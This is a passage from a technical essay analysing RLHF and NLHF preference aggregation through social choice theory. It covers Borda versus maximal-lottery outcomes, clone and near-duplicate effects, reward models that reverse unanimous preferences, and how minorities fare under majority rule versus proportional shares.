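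Without a KL penalty, RLHF always returns the response with the highest Borda score. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) calls this the *maximal Borda rule*. With a penalty, the Borda order determines which responses gain the most probability relative to the reference policy.

### Red beats blue

In the colour example from the previous section, two annotators rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green. Borda's rule picks red, with 7 points to blue's 6, but the maximal lottery always returns blue, the Condorcet winner. If we fit a Bradley–Terry model to these preferences, with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, we get:

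| Comparison | Share of annotators | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |

The model matches every colour's average win rate but mispredicts every individual comparison. Its predicted win rate for red is 18 percentage points too low against green and 18 points too high against blue. Red's score is about 0.3 above blue's. If the reference policy assigns red and blue equal probability, a policy trained with τ = 0.1 returns red about 21 times as often as blue.

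Much larger majorities can lose in the same way. Suppose most annotators rank b first and a second, while everyone else ranks a first and b last. With n candidates, a gets more points than b if b's supporters make up less than 1 − 1/n of the annotators. This threshold is two thirds with three candidates and 99% with a hundred, so b can lose even if 98% of annotators rank it first.

The result also depends on how often each response appears in the developer's comparisons. Red leads only because it always beats green, which helps less when green rarely appears. If green makes up less than a fifth of the responses drawn, blue gets the highest score, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Adding near-copies of green can move red ahead of blue. The maximal lottery doesn't depend on these frequencies, as long as every pair has enough comparisons for a good estimate.

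Developers usually draw candidates from a language model, which produces some responses far more often than others. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) examines the effect of this uneven sampling in models that predict the outcomes of events. When most candidates came from the model's own predictions, the order of the responses differed in 107 of 153 conditions from the order given by the ordinary Borda count, which weights all alternatives equally.

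### Keeping only the majority's choice

If developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair and the panels are large enough, every share becomes 0 or 1. If all candidates are also equally likely to appear, a response's Borda score depends only on how many others it beats by majority. Ranking responses by this number is *Copeland's rule*. Blue beats both other colours, so it now wins.

Copeland's rule always picks from the Smith set. If there are n responses and k of them are in the Smith set, each response in the set beats at least n − k others, while a response outside it beats at most n − k − 1. Discarding the sizes of majorities therefore makes RLHF Condorcet-consistent, at least if the reward model is flexible enough. But a 51% majority then counts as much as a unanimous one, and cycles often produce ties. For the twelve annotators, each of the three responses beats one other,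 so they tie.

Small panels may not change the winner. If three randomly drawn people judge each pair of colours, blue beats red in about 65% of panels, but red still has the highest Borda score. With panels of five, blue has the highest score.

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works so well in practice if it fails basic voting axioms. They prove that it satisfies majority and Condorcet consistency under certain assumptions. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, summarise this result as applying when a single evaluator labels each comparison. Each recorded share is then 0 or 1, as with majority voting, but it reflects one person's choice. In the colour example, there is a 40% chance that this person picks red over blue. If the data also contain many similar pairs, a network will tend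 to average over them, which moves the outcome back towards Borda's rule.

### Testing the difference

For the colour experiments in the previous section, Maura-Rivero and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They generated each dataset by repeatedly sampling two colours and a simulated person. They trained one copy of the model with a reward model and PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm), and another by self-play.

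Adding green changed only the RLHF policy's answer, as theory predicts. Another test used an evenly balanced cycle of red, green and blue. Self-play returned each colour about a third of the time, but RLHF almost always returned green.

In this cycle, all three colours have the same Borda score. Small accidents in the data or training decide which one the reward model scores slightly higher, and without a KL penalty the policy then puts nearly all its probability on that colour. Maura-Rivero and colleagues set the penalty to zero for both methods. They acknowledge that a penalty would reduce this problem, though it would do so by keeping the policy closer to the original model.

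The self-play method also had some advantages that it wouldn't have in practice. It looked up the share for each pair in the data, so it didn't have to learn a preference model, whereas RLHF had to learn its reward model. A tenth of each self-play batch was colours drawn with equal probability, so every colour kept being sampled. The experiments confirm the theory for a choice between two or three words, but they provide little evidence of how the methods compare on full-length responses.

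### The case for Borda

Red is a defensible choice. All five annotators rank it first or second, while two of them rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring broad acceptability over the support of a narrower majority, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise says it favours consensus candidates. If a model must give everyone the same answer, one that nearly everyone finds good may be better than one that 60% love and 40% hate.

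Even the example with a hundred candidates looks less absurd from this perspective. The 98% who lose their favourite get their second choice out of a hundred, while the other 2% avoid their last choice. If the top two responses are almost equally good, the majority loses very little. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues also defend RLHF on grounds of average utility, provided that training limits the size of the rewards.

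Borda scores are also easier to estimate. With a hundred candidates, RLHF needs only a hundred average win rates, whereas the maximal lottery can depend on any of the 4,950 pairwise margins.

Borda's rule measures how strongly an annotator prefers one response to another by counting the responses ranked between them. Two annotators rank green between red and blue, so each gives red a two-point lead over blue. The other three each give blue a one-point lead over red. Red therefore finishes one point ahead of blue, but only because of where the annotators ranked green. That ranking doesn't show how strongly they feel about red and blue. The first two may think all three colours are about equally nice, while the other three may really hate red.

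Critics of Borda's rule also object that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. This might be fine for medical advice, but it seems worse for poetry. The maximal lottery can favour compromises too, but it returns the same compromise every time only if no other response beats that compromise by majority.

### When everyone agrees

Neither rule should return a response if every annotator prefers the same alternative to it. Social choice theorists call such a response *dominated*, and they call a rule *ex post efficient* if it never returns one.

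A lottery can be wasteful even if it uses no dominated responses, so we can also compare whole lotteries. A lottery is efficient if no other lottery is at least as good for every annotator and better for at least one. What counts as better depends on how annotators compare lotteries, and Brandt and colleagues consider two main ways to do this:

- **Stochastic dominance:** an annotator weakly prefers p to q if, for every response x, p is at least as likely as q to return x or something better. Anyone who maximizes expected utility agrees, whatever utilities they attach to their ranking.
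- **Pairwise comparison:** as before, an annotator prefers the lottery whose draw is more likely to be the better one.

Suppose an annotator ranks four responses a, b, c, d from best to worst. Under both stochastic dominance and pairwise comparison, getting b for certain is better than a coin toss between b and c. Stochastic dominance can't rank b against a coin toss between a and d, because the answer depends on how strongly the annotator prefers a to b and b to d. Pairwise comparison treats the two as equally good, since the coin toss is as likely to give something better than b as something worse.

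Every improvement under stochastic dominance is also an improvement under pairwise comparison, but the reverse does not hold. Pairwise-comparison efficiency is therefore the stricter requirement. It implies stochastic-dominance efficiency, which in turn implies ex post efficiency.

Maximal lotteries meet the strictest requirement. The expected majority margin of q against p is the probability that an annotator prefers q's draw minus the probability that they prefer p's, averaged over annotators. If q is an improvement on p, none of these differences is negative and at least one is positive, so the margin is positive, which means p loses to q and is not maximal.

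A maximal lottery therefore never returns a dominated response. If it did, we could improve the lottery for every annotator by moving that response's probability to the response that dominates it. Brandl and colleagues credit Fishburn with this observation and Haris Aziz and coauthors with the stronger result about pairwise comparison.

Random dictatorship is efficient by stochastic dominance but not by pairwise comparison. Consider three annotators and four responses:

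| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | a | b | c |
| Second | x | x | x |
| Third | b | c | a |
| Worst | c | a | b |

Random dictatorship returns a, b and c each a third of the time. Each annotator prefers x to the result two thirds of the time. The maximal lottery and Borda's rule both return x.

A fully flexible reward model also respects unanimity. If everyone prefers x to y, then anyone who prefers y to any third response z also prefers x to z. Response x therefore beats z at least as often as y does, and it always beats y, so x has the higher Borda score.

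However, the Borda winner can fail the pairwise-comparison test. Suppose two annotators rank five responses a, b, d, e, c, two rank them c, b, d, e, a, and one ranks them a, c, b, d, e. Response b wins with 14 points, two more than a. By pairwise comparison, a coin toss between a and c is as good as b for the first four annotators and better for the fifth. But the first four would be trading their second choice for an even chance of their best or worst response. Many people would refuse that trade, so this failure is a weak argument against Borda's rule.

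### Rewards that reverse a unanimous preference

Training can't set each response's score independently in a real reward model, because the same weights produce all the scores. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied a simple case in which each response has a list of numerical features and the reward is a weighted sum of them. They proved that such a *linear* reward model, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss or any of a wide range of others, can score y above x even if every annotator prefers x to y.

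We can adapt their counterexample by treating its two features as length and accuracy:

| Response | Words | Accuracy (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 300 | 100 |
| b | 200 | 100 |
| c | 100 | 0 |

Two thirds of the annotators like length and accuracy, and value one point of accuracy as much as two extra words. They rank the responses a, b, c. The rest care only about brevity and rank them c, b, a.

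The best Bradley–Terry scores for a, b and c are about 0.94, 0.47 and 0. These are equally spaced, as are the lengths, so the linear model can produce them by giving 0.47 points per hundred words and ignoring accuracy. It then fits the data as well as an unrestricted model would. But it also gives a 200-word answer with an accuracy of 0 a higher reward than a 100-word answer with an accuracy of 100, although every annotator prefers the second.

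That comparison wasn't in the data, but adding a unanimous comparison doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose we add a response c′ that is one word shorter than c and one point more accurate, so everyone prefers it to c. If we refit the model with every annotator judging every pair, it assigns about 0.33 to a hundred extra words and 0.21 to a hundred extra points of accuracy. A word is still worth more than a point, so c′ scores below c.

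An unrestricted model could raise the score of c′ alone. The linear model can raise it only by changing weights that affect every other comparison, and the five disputed comparisons matter more to the total loss than the one between c and c′. The gap between c and c′ is only about 0.001, which would hardly affect a policy. But the same weights put the long, inaccurate answer 0.12 ahead of the short, accurate one. At τ = 0.1, that roughly triples the odds of the long answer over the short one, relative to the reference policy.

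Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority can reverse a unanimous preference. They propose a method that considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among these, it puts the response with the highest possible Copeland score first, then fills each later place the same way. This restores unanimity for the ranked responses, but developers would need to replace the usual loss minimization and know which preferences are unanimous.

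### Larger models and better data

A more flexible reward model can fit any particular small example, but Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree. It can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the weights have a suitable upper limit. Three annotators and two features are enough for both results.

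These counterexamples need more responses as the model grows. For polynomials of degree d, the construction uses d(d+1) + 2 carefully placed responses, which is 112 for degree ten. The theorems show that every fixed model of these kinds reverses a unanimous preference on some dataset, but they don't establish how often real reward models do so. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the problem extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

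Large groups of annotators rarely agree completely, so the axiom rarely applies to them. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that it matters more when developers judge responses by a few written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. If we treat each principle as a voter, a violation means that a response can be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher reward.

They also give an example with a single annotator, so the error doesn't require disagreement. Limiting the total size of a linear model's weights limits how far apart it can score responses. Comparisons between very different responses influence the weights most, and the model can get a comparison between similar responses wrong. Disagreement creates a similar limit even when no one imposes one, because large score differences increase the training loss when annotators are split.

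This suggests changing the data instead of the model. In the example with length and accuracy, a longer response was never less accurate, except for the tiny difference between c and c′. Hollender and Kraiczy consider an ideal dataset in which the differences between compared responses are all the same size and cover every direction equally. They prove that a linear reward trained on this data respects unanimity if at least two annotators have different priorities.

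To see why, we can represent each annotator's priorities and the reward model's weights as arrows. With perfectly balanced data, turning the model's arrow toward an annotator's always reduces that annotator's part of the loss. If the model got a unanimous preference wrong, we could turn its arrow toward every annotator's at once, without changing its length. This would lower the total loss, so the original weights could not have minimized it.

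Developers can easily make the differences equal in size by rescaling them. Covering all directions is much harder because embeddings often have thousands of dimensions. Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can still fail when the directions are balanced but the sizes vary. Even ideal data doesn't guarantee that the reward follows majority preferences.

### Restricted preference models in NLHF

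NLHF can fail in the same way, because it uses margins estimated by a preference model. If that model predicted each comparison from the difference between two linear scores, it would be a linear reward model. The Nash policy would then always return the long, inaccurate answer if the two answers above were the only options.

Actual preference models are more flexible because they take both responses as input together. Maura-Rivero and colleagues note that preference models agreed with human ratings more often than reward models did in experiments by Munos and colleagues.

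Dong and colleagues' analysis helps explain what this flexibility can and can't fix. They study reward models that compute each response's score from an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the response. They compare the loss of such a model with the loss of one that uses the true shares, and split the difference into two parts. One comes from responses that the embedding fails to distinguish, and the other from comparisons that no single score can fit, such as cycles.

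A more detailed embedding reduces the first part but can increase the second, because it may separate responses that form a cycle. In tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot comparisons, the total was often lowest for an embedding of intermediate size.

A preference model that can combine two embeddings in any way avoids the second part, since it doesn't need a single score, but the first part remains. If the embedding doesn't distinguish c from c′, the preference model predicts that they tie with each other and do equally well against each alternative. The Nash policy may then return c, although everyone prefers c′. In the necklace example, an embedding that merged the guide with the question would turn every comparison into a tie, so every policy would be an equilibrium.

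Preference models can also make a mistake that reward models can't. RLHF without a penalty never returns y if the reward model correctly scores x above y, but NLHF may return y even when the preference model correctly predicts that x beats it. Suppose everyone ranks three responses in the order x, y, z, and the preference model gets every comparison right except that it predicts z will beat x. The estimated margins form a cycle, so the Nash policy returns all three responses, including z, which everyone ranks last. NLHF never returns y if the preference model also predicts that x does at least as well as y against every other response. Balancing the data might help, but Hollender and Kraiczy's theorem covers only linear rewards.

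## Duplicate and nearly duplicate responses

Developers usually collect candidate responses by sampling from a language model, and many samples give the same answer in different words. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 responses, 80.5% compared time to a river. An earlier paper, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), had used almost the same prompt to argue that models converge on the same few ideas. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so the 80.5% figure is close to a worst case.

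Preference training can make the problem worse. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) measures the effect of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In a summarization model, DPO cut diversity of meaning from 0.46 to 0.24, but diversity of sentence structure only from 0.86 to 0.75.

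*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examines about 1.1 million poems by 16 models and concludes that models can write much more varied poems than they usually do. The number of versions of an answer on the list therefore depends on what the model tends to write and, as Halpern and colleagues add, on how developers filter the samples. That number is weak evidence of what annotators want, so it shouldn't affect the result.

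### Green is a clone of red

In the colour example, all five annotators rank green directly below red, which makes the two colours clones. Adding green, the inferior version of red, makes RLHF switch from blue to red. Maura-Rivero and colleagues present this reversal as a failure to ignore irrelevant alternatives, but it is also a clone effect.

*Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that under Borda's rule, this trick works for any losing response with at least one supporter. Suppose a share s of annotators prefer red to blue, and we add Q clones that everyone ranks just below red. Red beats every clone in every ranking, so it averages Q + s points per annotator. Blue averages (1 − s)(Q + 1), because only its supporters rank it above red and the clones. Red wins if

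$$Q>\frac{1}{s}-2.$$

Red needs one clone to win if 40% of annotators prefer it, and 99 if only 1% do. In the hundred-candidate example in the previous section, the response that 98% of annotators ranked first lost for the same reason, because the other 99 candidates were clones of one another.

A copy that does no better than the original against any response doesn't affect the maximal lottery. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this for a more cautious version of the rule in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, and their reasoning also applies to the rule itself. A lottery loses nothing by returning the original whenever it would have returned the copy, so the other responses keep the probabilities they could have had without the copy. This holds even if the two responses aren't similar.

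### Reweighting the data for a reward model

Real paraphrases are rarely exact clones, because with enough annotators, somebody will rank another response between them. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, therefore study nearly identical responses. They represent each response as a point in space, such as its embedding, and assume that each annotator values nearby responses almost equally. A training method is *robust to approximate clones* if, for every list of responses and every δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that when we add a response within ε of one already on the list, those two get rewards within δ of each other and no existing response's reward changes by more than δ. The definition assumes that the data show the true share of annotators who prefer each response in every pair.

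Standard Bradley–Terry training fails this test even when the new response is an exact copy. In their counterexample, annotators prefer a to b 64% of the time, b to c 64% of the time, and c to a 55% of the time. These are the Borda counts, with each response tying with itself:

| Response | Before copying c | After copying c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 1.41 | 1.91 |

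Response b now gets credit for beating c twice, so it overtakes a and gets the highest reward. The maximal lottery for these shares returns a and c about 42% of the time each, and b about 15% of the time. After the copying, c and its copy share c's 42%, and the probabilities of a and b stay the same.

Procaccia and colleagues also tested this with descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini, a language model, wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, then simulated three types of annotators who cared about different topics. A small neural network trained on 1,000 of the simulated annotators' comparisons gave romance the highest reward. When the researchers added a fourth topic, restaurants, that nearly duplicates food, art received the highest reward instead. They designed the test to show that the problem can occur, so it doesn't measure how often the problem occurs.

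Their solution is to give each response a weight w, equal to the share of the space of possible responses that is closer to it than to any other candidate. Suppose responses differ only in length, from 0 to 400 words, and the candidates have 100 and 300 words. Each gets a weight of 1/2. If we add a response with 302 words, the shortest one keeps its 1/2 and the other two split the rest almost evenly. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two weights:

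$$L_w(r)=-\sum_{y,z}w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y\succ z)\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2.$$

The last term, with λ > 0, stops the rewards from growing without limit. Procaccia and colleagues prove that minimizing this loss is robust to approximate clones. In the Paris test, adding restaurants hardly changed the rewards.

This doesn't fix the colour example. If red and green share half the weight equally, red still scores higher than blue, because green has a quarter of the weight and a fifth is enough to put red ahead. The theorem doesn't apply here because it covers copies that annotators value almost equally, and everyone prefers red to green. The weighted method still ranks responses by an average win rate, so a majority's favourite can lose.

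Developers must also decide which responses count as close. Among pairs of responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32% had an embedding similarity above 0.8, the threshold *Artificial Hivemind* used for convergence. A method that relied on such embeddings could treat different ideas as near-copies, such as "take one tablet" and "take ten tablets", which differ by a single word. Halpern and colleagues note that the weighting replaces the problem of finding duplicates with the problem of defining closeness. Berriaud (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, proposes general axioms for such weights, but developers would still have to choose the measure of distance.

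### A near-copy can change the maximal lottery

Without a KL penalty, exact clones can't take probability from other responses in a maximal lottery, but near-copies can. Suppose b beats a by a margin of e/2, so the lottery always returns b. We now add a′, a near-copy of a that beats both a and b by e/2. The margins of a and a′ against b differ by only e, but a′ is now the Condorcet winner, so the lottery always returns it, however small e is.

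A profile by Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, shows that ordinary rankings can produce these margins. With 1,001 annotators, it looks like this:

| | 500 annotators | 500 annotators | 1 annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | a′ | b | a′ |
| Middle | a | a | b |
| Worst | b | a′ | a |

Response b beats a by 501 votes to 500. When a′ is added, it beats each of the other responses by the same count. Only one annotator ranks anything between a and a′.

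Even improving the winning answer can make it lose. Suppose a beats b by 501 to 500, and the developer adds a polished version, a*:

| | 500 annotators | 500 annotators | 1 annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | a* | b | a |
| Middle | a | a* | b |
| Worst | b | a | a* |

All but one of the annotators prefer a* to a, but b beats a* by a single vote and loses to a by a single vote, so the three responses form a cycle. Adding a* takes the lottery from never returning b to returning it 99.8% of the time, because a now loses to a* by far more than b loses to a.

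### Why the rule still counts as continuous

These jumps are consistent with the theorem by Brandl and colleagues, which lists continuity among the rule's properties, because their version of continuity allows jumps at ties. As e approaches zero, the profile approaches one in which every pair ties and every lottery is maximal. Always returning b and always returning a′ are both acceptable there, so the condition holds.

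Away from ties, a close enough copy has little effect. Suppose b beats every other response by at least 0.1, and we add a near copy of one of the losing responses, with margins that differ from the original's by less than 0.1. The copy still loses to b, so the lottery doesn't change.

The same is true in a cycle, except that the probabilities may move slightly. For the twelve annotators with the cycle, the lottery gives a, b and c about 16.7%, 33.3% and 50%. Suppose we add a version of c that beats c, does as well as c against a, and loses to b by 0.01 less than c does. The new version replaces c in the lottery, and the probabilities become 15.8%, 33.7% and 50.5%.

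If the original lottery is unique, adding a close enough copy of a response changes every other response's probability by as little as we like, though the copy may take all of the original's share. How close the copy must be depends on the profile, and when two responses are almost tied, it must be extremely close. Since profiles can be arbitrarily close to a tie, no fixed standard of similarity keeps the change small for all of them.

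### Majority rule makes the jump unavoidable

Delemazure proves that every rule that follows the majority when there are two candidates has this problem. His theorem is about rules that name winners, but a similar argument works for lotteries. In his profile, b wins when the list is just a and b, and a′ wins when it is just a′ and b. Adding the missing near-copy to either list gives the same list of a, a′ and b. If adding a near-copy never changed b's probability much, that probability would have to be close to both 1 and 0 on the list of three.

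Random dictatorship avoids the jump because it doesn't follow the majority. In Delemazure's profile, it returns b with probability 501/1,001 before we add a′ and 500/1,001 afterwards. More generally, adding a near-copy changes another response's probability by at most the share of annotators who rank something between the copy and the original. However, the rule often returns the less popular of two answers.

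The jump is therefore a consequence of majority rule, and how much it matters depends on the responses. It matters little by the maximal lottery's own standard, since a policy that kept returning b would lose to a′ by only one vote in 1,001. But it moves 500 annotators from their favourite response to their least favourite, and another 500 the other way. This seems harmless if the responses are two gift guides. It is harder to accept if one reply to a grieving user is religious and the other secular, and a single annotator's opinion of a rewording determines which one everybody gets.

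Delemazure also considers a weaker requirement, that developers can remove at least one of the two near-copies without changing the outcome. The maximal lottery satisfies this whenever there is a Condorcet winner, because at most one of the near-copies can be that winner. In his profile, removing a leaves the outcome unchanged.

He then examined near-copies in real rankings, including 2,581 cases in which five people ranked four statements written by a language model. The closer two candidates were to being exact clones, the less likely removing one was to change the winner. This is encouraging, but he tested rules that pick a single winner, not maximal lotteries.

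### Choosing which responses to compare

Adding reworded copies of an answer can help it in a maximal lottery because each new wording is another chance to beat a rival answer, though the number of copies alone doesn't help. Suppose b beats the average wording of a by a margin of 0.02, and the margins for different wordings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02. A single wording of a has a 16% chance of beating b. With 20 independent wordings, there is a 97% chance that at least one beats b, in which case b is no longer the Condorcet winner.

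If annotators really prefer that wording, it deserves to do well. But b might also have better wordings that the model never produced. A fair comparison needs a similar search for good versions of both answers. Ordinary sampling doesn't provide this when the model produces one answer far more often. Deleting near-duplicates at random doesn't solve the problem, since it may remove the best version.

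Leaving a distinct answer off the list can affect the lottery more than leaving off a rewording. In the necklace example, if the list contains only the guide and the short answer, the lottery always returns the guide. Adding the response that asks the user a question creates the cycle and raises the short answer's probability from zero to a third. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) uses the same kind of cycle to prove that maximal lotteries are not *regular*, meaning that adding an option can make another option more likely.

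If a model rarely asks users questions, a developer could sample hundreds of guides and short answers without discovering this cycle. Asking the model for different kinds of answers may therefore be more useful than taking more samples with the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more diverse, at least as measured by embeddings.

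## What happens to minorities

Finding a wide range of responses doesn't mean that the trained model will use them. Suppose 51% of annotators rank three responses a, b, c and the other 49% rank them b, c, a. How often each response appears depends on the voting rule:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Borda's rule | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Random dictatorship | 51% | 49% | 0% |

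Response a beats each alternative by 51% to 49%, so it is the Condorcet winner and the maximal lottery always returns it. Almost half of the annotators get their last choice every time. Returning b instead would move them from their last choice to their first, and the majority only from its first choice to its second.

Borda's rule makes this switch. Per 100 annotators, b gets 149 points, a gets 102 and c gets 49. But RLHF protects this minority only because the list happens to include c, which everyone considers worse than b. If the developer removes c, a beats b by 51 points to 49, and Borda's rule also returns a every time.

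*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* criticizes both methods with a similar example that has only two responses. Both policies leave out almost half of the population, and they switch completely from one response to the other when a tiny share of annotators changes sides.

### Mixing depends on cycles, not on numbers

Shi and colleagues argue that NLHF at least partly preserves the diversity of people's preferences because its policy mixes responses when there is no Condorcet winner. But there can be a Condorcet winner even when the minority is large. If preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model without ties, for example, the policy always returns the same response, however close the votes are.

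Even in a cycle, the probabilities don't follow the sizes of the groups. In the earlier cycle with 100 annotators, 48 rank a first and only three rank b first, but the maximal lottery chooses a with probability 2% and b with probability 4%.

This happens because only the 49 annotators who like c best prefer c to b. The margin of b over c is therefore 1 − 2 × 0.49 = 0.02, which is the probability of a under the formula for three-way cycles. Whenever annotators hold only the three rankings that make up such a cycle, a response's probability is one minus twice the share of annotators who rank it second.

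### Majority rule or proportional shares

In the earlier example with three annotators and two responses, majority rule gave people their preferred response more often than random dictatorship did. More generally, if a share s of people prefer a, the average person's chance of getting their preferred response is s when the model always returns a. It is s² + (1 − s)² when random dictatorship gives each side its proportional share:

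| Share who prefer a | Always return a | Proportional shares |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |

The advantage of majority rule almost disappears when the vote is close. Majority rule also keeps unpopular responses away from people who don't want them. If 10% of annotators prefer an answer that repeats a medical myth, proportional shares would give the myth to 10% of the users who ask.

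The argument for proportional shares is that they spread losses across both groups. With a 51% majority, about half of all people get the wrong response under either proportional shares or majority rule, but under majority rule it is always the same half. This matters less if people are in the majority on some prompts and in the minority on others, because their losses even out. If religion divides people the same way on prompt after prompt, one group may never get the response it wants under majority rule.

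*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) makes a similar argument about reward models. When developers average everyone's preferences, training favours the more common ones, even if the members of a minority agree with one another. The paper warns that the problem could build up in AI agents, which may rely on the same reward model for successive decisions. In a controlled experiment, learning rewards separately narrowed the gap between groups.

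### Why changing the payoff doesn't give proportional shares

Shi and colleagues prove that no choice of payoffs from a large class makes NLHF produce proportional shares.

*Preference matching*, a target that Jiancong Xiao and coauthors proposed in 2024, assumes that preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model with scores r. It requires the policy to return each response y with probability proportional to e^(r(y)). If there are only two responses and 51% of people prefer the first, the policy returns the first 51% of the time. If annotators choose their rankings by the Luce model, each response's probability equals the share of annotators who rank it first, as in random dictatorship.

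Xiao and coauthors reach this target by slightly changing RLHF's objective. For NLHF, Shi and colleagues consider any target π* that gives every response a positive probability. When the policy returns y and its opponent returns a different response z, the policy receives

$$f\!\left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(z)}\right),$$

where f is a smooth function. When both return the same response, the policy receives a constant C. Neither f nor C may depend on the target or on the number of possible responses, n. These payoffs include every smooth transformation of NLHF's preference probabilities, because under a Bradley–Terry model the ratio of two target probabilities determines how many people prefer each response. The theorem says that no choice of f and C makes the target the only equilibrium for every possible target.

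A target can be the unique equilibrium only if it does equally well against every response the opponent might return. With five or more responses, this holds for all targets only if f(x) = B + D/x and C = B − D(n − 1), for some constants B and D. Since C can't depend on n, D must be zero, which makes all the payoffs equal and every policy an equilibrium, not just the target.

If the payoffs may depend on n, one solution is to give the policy n − 1 when the two responses match and subtract π\*(z)/π\*(y) when they don't. An opponent then gains by returning whichever response the policy uses too rarely compared with the target, so the target is the only policy an opponent can't exploit.

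A developer with a fixed list of candidates knows n and could use this payoff. For a language model, n is the number of all possible responses. Two long responses would almost never be identical during training, but when they were, the payoff would be enormous. This solution therefore doesn't look practical.

### Estimating proportional shares from comparisons

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* doesn't use a game and doesn't require an exact match. Let w(y) be the share of annotators who rank y first. *Population-proportional alignment* requires that

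$$\pi(y)\ \ge\ \alpha\,w(y)\quad\text{for every response } y,$$

where α is positive but may depend on the profile. Even in this weak form, the axiom forbids giving zero probability to a response that some share of annotators likes best. This makes it incompatible with Condorcet consistency. If 51% prefer a and 49% prefer b, a Condorcet-consistent rule never returns b.

A second new axiom limits how much a group can raise the probability of its favourite response by misreporting its preferences. The paper also requires two older properties. If everyone prefers one response to another, the policy must return the preferred one at least as often, and moving a response up in someone's ranking must never lower its probability. Maximal lotteries satisfy the first property but not the second.

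Pairwise comparisons don't reveal how many people rank each response first, but they do give an upper limit. Anyone who ranks y first prefers it to every alternative, so y's share of first choices can't exceed its win rate against its toughest opponent. The method calculates this worst win rate u(y) for each response and makes the probabilities proportional to it:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{u(y)}{\sum_z u(z)}.$$

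In the 51/49 example, the worst win rates of a, b and c are 51%, 49% and 0%, so the method gives the same result as random dictatorship. The two also match for the twelve annotators with the cycle, where both give a, b and c probabilities of 1/3, 1/4 and 5/12.

The estimate can also be far off. Suppose there are 100 responses and every pair ties. All the worst win rates are then equal, so each response gets 1%. But the same ties could arise if half of the annotators ranked one response first and the other half ranked it last. That response would then get a fiftieth of its proportional share. The paper proves that with n responses, no method that uses only pairwise shares can guarantee more than 2/n of the proportional share.

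In practice the guarantee can be much stronger. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the worst win rates added up to about 3.8, which guarantees every film at least 26% of its proportional share. The film that did worst under the method actually received 49% of its share. RLHF and NLHF each gave zero probability to some film that was somebody's favourite. But their recommendations beat a randomly chosen film about 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the new method.

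The results for language models are less clear. One test simulated a population split 80/20 between two groups. When the groups disagreed about whether responses should be friendly, the worse-off group received 50% of its proportional share, compared with 38% under DPO. When they disagreed about how expert the responses should be, the figures were 14% and 13%, so the method barely helped.

The method gives up protection against duplicates as well as majority rule. Suppose the developer adds a second version of a, and annotators are evenly divided about which version is better. Both versions have a worst win rate of 50%, while b still has 49%. The probability of b falls from 49% to 33%, although nobody has changed their mind about b. Random dictatorship and the maximal lottery both avoid this problem.

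Developers can also compromise between proportional shares and majority rule by multiplying each u(y) by e^(βu(y)) before rescaling. At β = 0 the method is unchanged, and as β grows it approaches a Condorcet-consistent rule. With two responses and β = 10, a 51% majority's preferred response is chosen 56% of the time, while a 90% majority's is chosen more than 99.9% of the time. Treating close votes differently from clear ones in this way seems sensible, but small minorities get little from it.

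### Protecting groups that developers can identify

If developers know which group each annotator belongs to, they can check how well a lottery does within each group. Khalaf and colleagues do this for the LMArena votes, grouping them by the language of the prompt. The maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, but preferences differed a lot between languages. For example, speakers of other languages liked Gemini 2.0 Flash more, relative to Claude Opus 4 Thinking, than voters did overall.

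They propose a *robust lottery*, which prepares for changes in the mix of groups. If group k has margins M⁽ᵏ⁾ and makes up a share wₖ of the population, the robust lottery solves

$$\max_p\ \min_{w\in W}\ \min_q\ p^{\top}\Big(\sum_k w_k M^{(k)}\Big)q.$$

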